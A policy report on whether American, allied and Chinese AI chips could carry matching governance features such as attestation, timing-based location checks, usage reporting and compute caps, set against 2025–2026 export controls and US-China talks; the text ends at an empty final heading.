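# Matching Governance Features on American, Allied and Chinese AI Chips

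## AI chips, export controls and the idea of matching obligations

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying very large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a handful. Engineers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Companies that train leading models connect tens of thousands of accelerators, sometimes far more, and run them together for weeks or months.

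Governments see AI chips as a good place to apply controls because so much of AI depends on them and so few companies make them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. A newer idea is to build functions into the chips that let an outsider check or limit what they do. China makes its own accelerators, so putting these functions only on American chips would leave a gap, and Beijing has little reason to accept them on Chinese chips if American chips don't have them. One possible answer is a deal on matching obligations, under which American, allied and Chinese chips would all carry the same or equivalent functions.

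### Who designs the chips and who makes them

Nvidia, in California, sells more accelerators than any other company. Its chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of processor originally made for video games. AMD, also in California, sells competing GPUs. The other large American designers are hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. Google designs the TPU, Amazon designs Trainium and Microsoft designs Maia, mostly for their own data centres and the customers who rent time in them.

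None of these companies owns a factory that can make such chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of them from the companies' designs, some now at a plant in Arizona. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and American and Japanese firms supply much of the other factory equipment. A few allied companies also design accelerators, among them Rebellions and FuriosaAI in South Korea and Graphcore in Britain, but they are small, so the allies matter to a matching deal chiefly because American chips are made in their factories.

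China's main AI chip designer is Huawei, with its Ascend line. Cambricon and Hygon sell rival chips, and Alibaba and Baidu design some for their own clouds. SMIC, a contract manufacturer in Shanghai, fabricates the Ascend. It cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines because the Dutch government does not license their sale to China. It uses older machines instead, which require more steps and produce more defective chips. Observers disagree about how far behind this leaves China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "probably many years" in November 2026 while defending American chip policy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

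### Where American export law stops

The working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes how American licensing works. An exporter needs a licence to ship an AI chip above a certain performance level if the chip contains American components or its maker used American tools or software. An Nvidia chip from a Taiwanese factory meets that test, so the US government can attach conditions to its sale almost anywhere, which could include requiring a particular function in the chip. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, asked for ideas about hardware that would limit the training of large models, and suggested that chips with such hardware might be exempt from some restrictions.

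When Huawei designs an Ascend chip in Shenzhen, SMIC fabricates it in Shanghai and a Chinese cloud company installs it in Guizhou, no American exporter applies for a licence that officials could refuse. Even so, the Bureau warned companies in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could breach American rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to produce them. That warning matters to a bank or cloud company that does business in the United States, but it does not enable American officials to change the chip's design. The United States can slow Huawei and SMIC by withholding machines, memory and software they want, but adding a new circuit or new firmware to a Chinese chip for the Chinese market requires the Chinese government's consent.

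The share of Chinese computing that American conditions could affect may also be falling. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get under licence, and that few were ordering it while they built up their own supply. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies that use American chips through data centres abroad, as CNA reported in *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Four days later Trump acknowledged the drawback of restricting sales, saying that if America did not sell chips to the Chinese, they would make their own. "You have to understand, China makes chips too," he said, as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

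### What a governance feature is

A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware or its server that lets someone other than the operator check or limit how the chip is used. CNAS calls these "hardware-enabled mechanisms" and notes that they are common elsewhere. Apple uses one to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. Four kinds matter most for a deal between governments.

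- **Attestation** is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or configuration, which an outsider can check. It rests on a root of trust, meaning protected hardware with a secret key inside.
- **Location verification** is a check that a chip is where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends a signal and times the reply; since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply puts an upper limit on the distance.
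- **Usage reporting** is regular disclosure of how much computation a chip or cluster has done, and for what class of work.
- **A cap** is a limit on the number of chips, on their combined speed, or on the computation spent on one training run.

A cap can rest on a promise alone or be enforced by the hardware. CNAS describes two designs for hardware enforcement. One limits fast communication to a set number of chips, so that an operator cannot build a cluster big enough to train a leading model. The other is an offline licence for a certain amount of work. The chip meters its own operations and slows down or stops when the licence runs out.

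According to the paper, today's commercial versions would be inadequate because their makers do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. For export controls, that attacker is a smuggler or a foreign intelligence service. Under matching obligations, it is also the government of the country where the chips are located, whether that is the United States or China.

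### Three ways for obligations to match

The simplest form of matching obligations is one rule for all chips. Every data-centre accelerator above a given speed, whether from Nvidia, AMD, Google or Huawei, has to produce the same type of attestation when an inspector asks for it. This rule is easy to state and hard to call unfair, but it can still affect countries unequally. To use invented figures, if one American chip did the work of three Chinese ones, a cap of 100,000 chips per data centre would allow an American data centre three times the computing power of a Chinese one.

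Equivalent burdens are meant to deal with this by giving each country different duties that both governments agree are about equally demanding. In the invented case, that could mean 100,000 chips for an American data centre and 300,000 for a Chinese one. Or American chips with a strong root of trust might report their usage electronically, while Chinese operators whose chips lack one allow inspectors and meters into the building. These duties are hard to compare, because somebody has to decide how many signed reports an inspector's visit is worth, and a three-to-one chip ratio will be wrong as soon as either country releases a new chip.

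Governments can also take steps in turn. The United States might switch on attestation for outside checks at one American data centre, and China might do the same at one of its own within six months. Only then would both move on to usage reports. Neither government has to trust the other much at the start, but one has to go first. If the process stalls before the other matches its latest step, the government that moved last has given more than it got. Governments can also combine the forms, for example by phasing in a single rule for all.

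Under a one-sided inducement, only Chinese chips carry the features, and China gets something else in return. For example, Huawei could put location verification into every new Ascend chip, and in return the Commerce Department could license the sale of chips better than the H200 to China. Both governments still give something up, but only China accepts a standing check on its own computing, in exchange for permissions that the United States can refuse to renew.

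Most American proposals for chip features belong to neither type. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department exempt exported hardware with certain security and governance features from new restrictions, and the Chip Security Act also concerns exported American chips. Such schemes would not cover Ascend chips in China or Nvidia chips that stay in the United States.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

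Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the first two summits they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). So far reciprocity has meant trade, though the word sounds promising for matching obligations. The May summit chartered a Board of Trade, and by September the two governments had reached a consensus there on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of nonsensitive goods in each direction, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). This is a fair example of equivalent burdens, since the sums are equal but the goods differ. However, customs officers can count the result, and the limit to nonsensitive goods excludes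 the hard cases.

In September, the United States and China held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, at the eighth round, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Officials who handle tariffs are used to trading one thing for another, so they may find it more natural to negotiate an inducement than a common technical rule.

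The September summit then produced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communication about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House described them in nearly the same words, except that the White House used "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House text does not define an incident. Even this channel would need matching duties at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

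American officials immediately set limits on dialogue. White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Trump said that a country in the lead does not open up to its rival. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) records that by 10 November Bessent was speaking of "balance and reciprocity" and of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. Those methods do not cover the chips that the models run on.

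After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. China's public account is less specific. In the Xinhua version quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details.

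The year produced talks, a channel for alerts and a spoken understanding, but the announced terms of all three do not cover chips. Neither government is known to have proposed matching obligations on AI chips. The idea exists only in research papers, and much of that research has other aims. CNAS, for instance, lists checking compliance with future international agreements as one use of chip features, but it addresses its recommendations to American policymakers and focuses mainly on making export controls work better.

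Analysts who follow the talks expect little more for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, VOA reported. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan interpreted Washington's position as managing risks jointly while keeping America's technological advantage. If he is right, that position is compatible with the incident channel but not with a cap on American chips.

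UDN reported that the two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place. The leaders should next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Vesti's *Трамп* reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend, but RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?* reports that he promised only that China would be represented in some way. The United States chairs the G20 and has asked the group not to govern AI.

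## What Beijing objects to and what matching obligations would offer it

The case for matching obligations depends on a guess that Beijing would accept controls on Chinese chips if American chips carried them too. Nobody has tested this directly. The closest test came in the summer of 2025, when American politicians wanted location checks in exported chips and Chinese regulators responded by targeting Nvidia.

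### The H20 case

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. While the ban was in force, members of Congress proposed laws to combat chip smuggling. On 5 May Representative Bill Foster announced plans for a bill to verify the location of AI chips after they are sold (Reuters, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May. On 15 May a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced their own version, which would require companies to include location verification in chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025).

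In mid-July the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Asia Times describes this as part of a trade for Chinese rare earths, but China's commerce ministry denied that Beijing had asked for it. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), from the newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that scepticism about the chip rose sharply in China afterwards. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to control a device or take data from it. Within days the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

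On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. It cited the American lawmakers' call for "tracking and positioning" functions. It also claimed that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator did not name the experts or present any technical findings of its own. It demanded that Nvidia explain the risks and hand over supporting material. The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, as CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported.

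A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review was the greater threat. The regulator had opened one on the American memory maker Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it within two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

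State media joined in the next day with a commentary demanding "convincing security proofs", as Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* reported. Many outlets treated the commentary as the official view of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, but David Bandurski of the China Media Project pointed out that it never appeared in the printed paper. It was a chatty post by one of the paper's younger editors on its WeChat account. That makes it good evidence that someone wanted to make Nvidia uncomfortable, but not that the leadership had a settled view.

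The effect on purchases is better evidence. By 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work, as one would expect if officials really feared backdoors. But they also discouraged ordinary commercial use, where they had another motive. Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, and some commentators quoted by Asia Times thought strong H20 sales would take customers from Huawei's Ascend. The case shows that Beijing will treat an American location check as a threat before any law requires one, but not how much of the reaction was fear and how much was industrial policy.

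### American control, or any control?

Most Chinese criticism of chip monitoring concerns who does the monitoring. In the Xinhua commentary *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, Zeng (2025) wrote that American politicians were turning commercial hardware into "government-controlled surveillance devices" and claimed that the Chip Security Act could allow someone to disable chips remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch. That may not reassure a Chinese buyer much, since Zeng could also point to reports that American authorities had hidden trackers in server shipments. Zeng does not discuss checks that China would run itself or share with the United States.

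The Ministry of State Security's advice has the same gap. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use "domestically developed controllable chips", which presumably means controllable by China. An Ascend chip that signed statements about itself with a key held in China might meet that standard, though who holds the key also affects whether an American inspector could trust the statements. Other critics worry about the supply chain. The Fujian-based writer Chen Kai, citing the chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, told readers that someone could plant malicious code while a chip was being made, packaged or tested, and that Chinese users would struggle to find it. An Ascend made in Shanghai avoids most of this danger, unless a deal required Huawei to include an American-designed circuit.

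A second complaint is discrimination. In June 2026 the commerce ministry's He Yongqian urged Washington to "stop discriminatory measures against China" (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026). In July, as three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, were about to enter the Senate's annual defence bill, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang told Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called the new rule on chips in overseas data centres "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to what people do in another.

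Matching obligations would seem to answer the charges of discrimination and long-arm jurisdiction, because the same rule would cover everyone's chips and China would have agreed to it by treaty. However, lifting the restrictions would also end the discrimination, and the three spokespeople were asking for that, not for access to American data centres.

Yao Xu and Li Chenyao, two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, come closer to arguing for reciprocity in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). They examined a draft American rule on chip purchases worldwide, which was withdrawn in March 2026. The rule would have required a foreign company building a medium-sized cluster to disclose its business model, its customers and the architecture of its AI models. Yao and Li called this "a largely one-way transparency requirement". They also expected American officials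 to claim a right to enter foreign data centres, look at the servers and read the operating logs.

Two-way transparency should help with the objection that transparency is one-way, but Yao and Li also objected that such inspections challenge the host country's "judicial sovereignty and data security". They were thinking of hosts in Europe and Southeast Asia, which are on friendlier terms with Washington than China is. The same objection would apply to an American official reading logs in Guizhou, even if a Chinese official were reading logs in Virginia.

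Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing favour cooperation but are cautious about disclosure. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, support expert dialogue, better communication about AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Sun Chenghao adds that nuclear weapons "and other key strategic capabilities" are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be difficult in the near term. He was not writing about chips, but if Beijing comes to see its largest AI clusters as strategic capabilities, his point counts against matching obligations, which require mutual transparency.

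Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes of International Studies complained in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that Chinese firms in America face "a lack of reciprocity in market access". He thought Beijing would find it hard to accept an unequal trade deal, and he listed easier export controls among the things it wanted. The word "reciprocity" can mislead here, because this is a demand to trade on equal terms, which is different from asking to inspect on equal terms.

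No Chinese official is known to have said what China would do if the United States offered to put the same features on its own chips, perhaps because Washington has made no such offer. Chinese engineers and military planners may well have discussed the question, but English statements written for foreign readers are a poor guide to what they tell each other in Chinese. So although Chinese objections to American control are well documented, an objection to every kind of outside check is only a reasonable inference from what the scholars write about sovereignty and secrecy.

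### What Beijing did with the H200

Beijing's handling of the H200 is further evidence of what it will let Chinese companies buy. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell this stronger chip to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department issued the rule in January. Many Chinese companies wanted the chip, but their government held them back, so Bessent's later remark that few were ordering it doesn't show a lack of demand.

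By early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), which indicates that buyers still wanted the chips.

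Officials have not refused the chips outright. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licences granted case by case, and that most of each company's American-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Officials were considering fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Information, a technology publication cited by CNA. They wanted companies to use the H200s for training models and Chinese chips for running them. Officials appear to be rationing American chips, letting in enough for the work that Chinese chips do badly and keeping the rest of the market for Huawei and its rivals.

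One explanation is that Beijing fears what the chips might contain or transmit. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, in the same collection as Su, attributed Beijing's hesitation partly to concern that buying H200s would create new security vulnerabilities. That would fit the H20 case, but keeping most of the allowance abroad is an odd way to deal with a backdoor, since American officials can reach a chip in Malaysia more easily than one in Guizhou. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500. The orders don't guarantee permission to import the cards, but companies that expected a general ban on Nvidia products would be unlikely to order $35 billion worth.

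Industrial policy explains the pattern better. Huawei needs customers, and a Chinese company that can buy all the H200s it wants has less reason to put up with the problems of Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, reportedly tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. Relying on American chips is also risky, because Washington has already banned the H20 once and could do the same with the H200.

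American conditions probably account for less. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists a cap on shipments to China at 50 per cent of the volume sold to American customers, screening of buyers, testing in the United States and a 25 per cent tariff. These conditions raise costs and slow shipments, but they can hardly have stopped 600,000 chips that had already reached Hong Kong. Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and gave no reason. By then China had largely refused delivery, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

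The last explanation is that Chinese companies could get American computing without importing it. They rented it from data centres in other countries, as NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* describes. The November rule requires licences for such rentals and gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain them. If the rented supply ends and Beijing still leaves the H200s in Hong Kong, industrial policy and fear of dependence become much more likely explanations. If Beijing lets the chips in, it was probably relying on rented ones.

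Beijing has given up a lot of useful computing rather than let its companies depend on chips that Washington can cut off. More H200s are therefore a weak incentive for it to accept controls, though a better chip might tempt it more. Matching obligations would at least not add to that dependence, since a governance feature on an Ascend chip would not make anyone buy from Nvidia.

### What Beijing would gain and what it would still lack

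Beijing's most obvious gain would be equal status. Chinese inspectors would have the same rights over American chips as American inspectors would have over Chinese ones, and Xi could present the deal at home as one between equals. That has some value to a government that often complains about discrimination. That value is hard to judge, because Trump already treats China as a peer, as Hsiao notes, and Beijing has given up nothing on chips to get that.

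Information would be more valuable to Beijing. Attestation could show how many accelerators an American data centre held and of which types, and usage reports could show how much computation went into large training runs. American companies publish some of this when it suits them, but Beijing cannot check it. In exchange, Washington would learn how many working Ascends China had, and with that, how effective American export controls were. Beijing is trying to overcome those controls by building its own chips, so this may be the disclosure it would least want to make.

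Beijing might also get some assurance about American projects. A cap on training runs, if it worked, would make it harder for an American company to train a model far beyond anything in China without warning. Xiao Qian at Tsinghua worries that governments may mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Usage reports would help only a little, since they could not show what anyone intended.

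Matching obligations would not give China access to more chips. Even if Nvidia put attestation on every accelerator in America, the Commerce Department could still refuse to license any for China, SMIC still could not buy ASML's best machines, and the November rule would still apply. Yet Beijing seems to want relief from such measures most of all. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said during the Shenzhen summit, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Negotiators could add relief to a matching deal, but Beijing might then accept the matching obligations for the sake of the relief, and we would learn little about how much it values reciprocity.

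Beijing also has to consider whether Washington would keep its word. Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, found on a visit to Beijing and Shanghai that foreign-policy specialists did not trust Trump to stick to his deals and feared that American politics could wreck even a solid agreement. Hsiao thinks this is why Beijing is unlikely to offer much for a bigger bargain on technology. China could switch off its own reporting if the Americans stopped theirs, but it could not take back what it had already disclosed. It is unknown how Chinese leaders would weigh that risk against a view into American data centres. The people with most to say about it, in the armed forces and the Ministry of State Security, rarely discuss such things in public.

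## Attestation: how a chip would prove its identity and location to the other government

Under a matching deal, a Chinese official would need a way to verify that a rack in Virginia holds the chips its owner declared, and an American official would need the same for a rack in Guizhou. Attestation is the usual proposal. Data-centre operators already use it to check their own machines, and the cryptography behind it is decades old. It is much harder when the government under inspection has physical control of the chip and the building, and considerable influence over the manufacturer.

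### One attestation, step by step

A chip signs messages with its private key, the secret key in its root of trust. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. A typical exchange has five steps.

1. At the factory, the maker puts a private key in the chip, or has the chip generate one internally. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model.
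2. When the chip starts up, its root of trust computes a hash of the firmware. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original.
3. The inspector's computer sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. Without this step, an operator could record one good reply and play it back for years.
4. The chip signs the challenge and the hash together and returns them.
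5. The inspector's computer checks the signature and the certificate, compares the hash with a list of approved firmware, and looks the chip up in a registry of owners and declared locations.

If all this works, the inspector knows that a particular key has just signed a reply and that the chip reported approved firmware, but not who is renting the chip, what it is computing, or whether the operator has ten thousand more in an undeclared building.

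### What today's chips can do

Nvidia already offers nearly the whole sequence. According to a technical post it published in May 2026, software on the server collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates based on Nvidia's root of trust. The server sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. So Nvidia certifies the GPU's signing key, sets the reference values and runs the check.

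The other American designers have parts of the same system. AMD's server processors can attest to the state of the virtual machines that run on them, and AMD advertises integrity checks for its newer GPUs. Google fits its servers with a security chip called Titan, and Amazon's Nitro and Microsoft's Cerberus chips do a similar job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) reports that Amazon is also working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between servers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that encrypted links could help verify which accelerators work together in a cluster.

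These systems mostly let a cloud company check its own servers or a customer check a rented one. It is less clear to what extent an individual TPU, Trainium or Maia chip can identify itself to an outsider, and no hyperscaler is known to let a foreign government request that identification.

There is less public documentation for Huawei's Ascend. In 2024 researchers at Huawei described Ascend-CC, a design that protects models and data on an Ascend chip from the server around it and includes attestation of the task the chip is running. So Huawei's engineers know how to build attestation into a chip. But a foreign inspector can't learn from a research design which Ascends now in service have protected keys, or how well those keys would stay secret if someone took the chip apart.

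### Location by timing

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge left, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × (10 ms ÷ 2) = 1,000 km

Routers, winding cables and the chip's own processing all add time, so a chip tends to look further away than it is. A cheat can add delay but cannot remove any, so it is hard to make a distant chip look close. Inspectors who suspect a government of building a special link would have to allow for radio signals, which travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the same 10-millisecond reply could come from a chip up to 1,500 km away.

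Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore receives its signed reply within 1 millisecond of sending a request. The chip must then be inside a circle with a radius of 100 km around the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds over ordinary fibre. Each extra server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark, adds another circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

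*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, made an early case for this method and judged it the most promising. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers have since demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100, using Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also cites H100 demonstrations as evidence that the method is feasible. Neither account gives measured errors or describes an attempt to cheat. They support the claim that an H100 can answer timed challenges when its owner cooperates, which is a much easier test than one with a hostile owner.

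The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* puts median accuracy at about 60 miles, or nearly 100 km. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to a Tech Times report relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same industrial park. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. At the $25,000 a year per server that Transformer cites from IAPS, 500 would cost $12.5 million a year, a trivial sum for either government.

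An export official uses location checks to learn whether a chip has left a country such as Malaysia. Under a matching deal, both governments would already know that the declared Ascends are in China, and would use the checks to confirm that each is still in its declared building. That requires landmark servers nearby, inside the other country. Guiyang, in Guizhou, is more than 600 km from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi could at best show that a chip in Guiyang was within roughly 600 km of Hanoi, which would not rule out a move to another data centre.

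An embassy or consulate might be a good place for a landmark, since the host government could slow its connection but could not make signals travel faster than light. Another approach is to tolerate false reports from some landmarks. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) combines signed timing messages with geometric tests, and its protocols are meant to work even if a large fraction of participants cheat. But the paper is about locating internet addresses, and a government that controls every network in the country might control more participants than the protocols can tolerate.

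### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia includes location checking in Fleet Intelligence instead of selling it separately. It introduced this free service in 2025, mainly as a tool for data-centre managers. Software on each server reports temperatures, power use and errors, and the service runs integrity checks daily or on demand. The software cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can see what it collects. In December 2025 Nvidia was estimating location from GPU data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

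The service monitors Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It could not attest Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, including the H200s now in Hong Kong. This seems to be a limit of the service, not the hardware, because Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows Hopper systems attesting by other means.

Until recently customers could choose whether to join Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. In early November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau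 of Industry and Security.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, including other makers' chips. On that estimate, the tool covers about 0.5 per cent of them. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it applies to or what happens to a company that refuses. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, says his company would adopt the tool if that helped to get its customers approved.

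Nvidia's requirement is a useful precedent for a matching deal because it makes attestation a condition of doing business without waiting for a new chip. But it does not cover data centres in the United States, and it mentions only the American government. Even Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data. If China's commerce ministry asked for the same reports on chips in Virginia, Nvidia would need American permission and probably a different system.

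### When the checker is a rival government

If Huawei kept copies of its chips' private keys, Beijing could use them to hide the transfer of 5,000 Ascend chips from a declared data centre to a secret one. Huawei would install software at the declared site that imitates the missing chips and signs with their keys. Every reply would have a valid signature and arrive on time, because the software would be running in the right building. Chinese officials would worry that Nvidia could do the same on a secret order from Washington.

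One remedy is to have each chip generate its key internally, so that the maker never has a copy. Inspectors from both countries would add the public key to a list before the chip left the factory. If Huawei or Nvidia later certified an extra key, inspectors would reject it because it was not on the list.

That list is the start of the registry. A complete registry would be sensitive because it would show how many accelerators each company has in each building, which a military planner could use to choose targets. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, still want one so that inspectors can pick chips at random and look for tampering, governments can tell whose chip was used to break a rule, and someone can check that nobody is stockpiling chips without the protections. They would also register data centres, chip factories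 and some kinds of chipmaking machines.

The two governments might not have to hand over the whole registry. A joint body could hold it and release only the entries that inspectors draw for a visit. Or each government could give the other a hash of every entry and reveal the entry itself only when inspectors draw it. Inspectors could then detect any later change to an entry, because it would no longer match its hash. But the number of hashes would reveal how many chips each country had declared.

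A hash can show that a chip is running version 12 of Nvidia's firmware, but not whether version 12 contains a hidden command. Before adding that version to the list of approved firmware, Chinese inspectors would want to read the source code, build the firmware from it and confirm that the hash matches. Nvidia updates its firmware regularly, so they would have to repeat this for each version, and a slow review could hold up an urgent security fix.

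### A design both governments could trust

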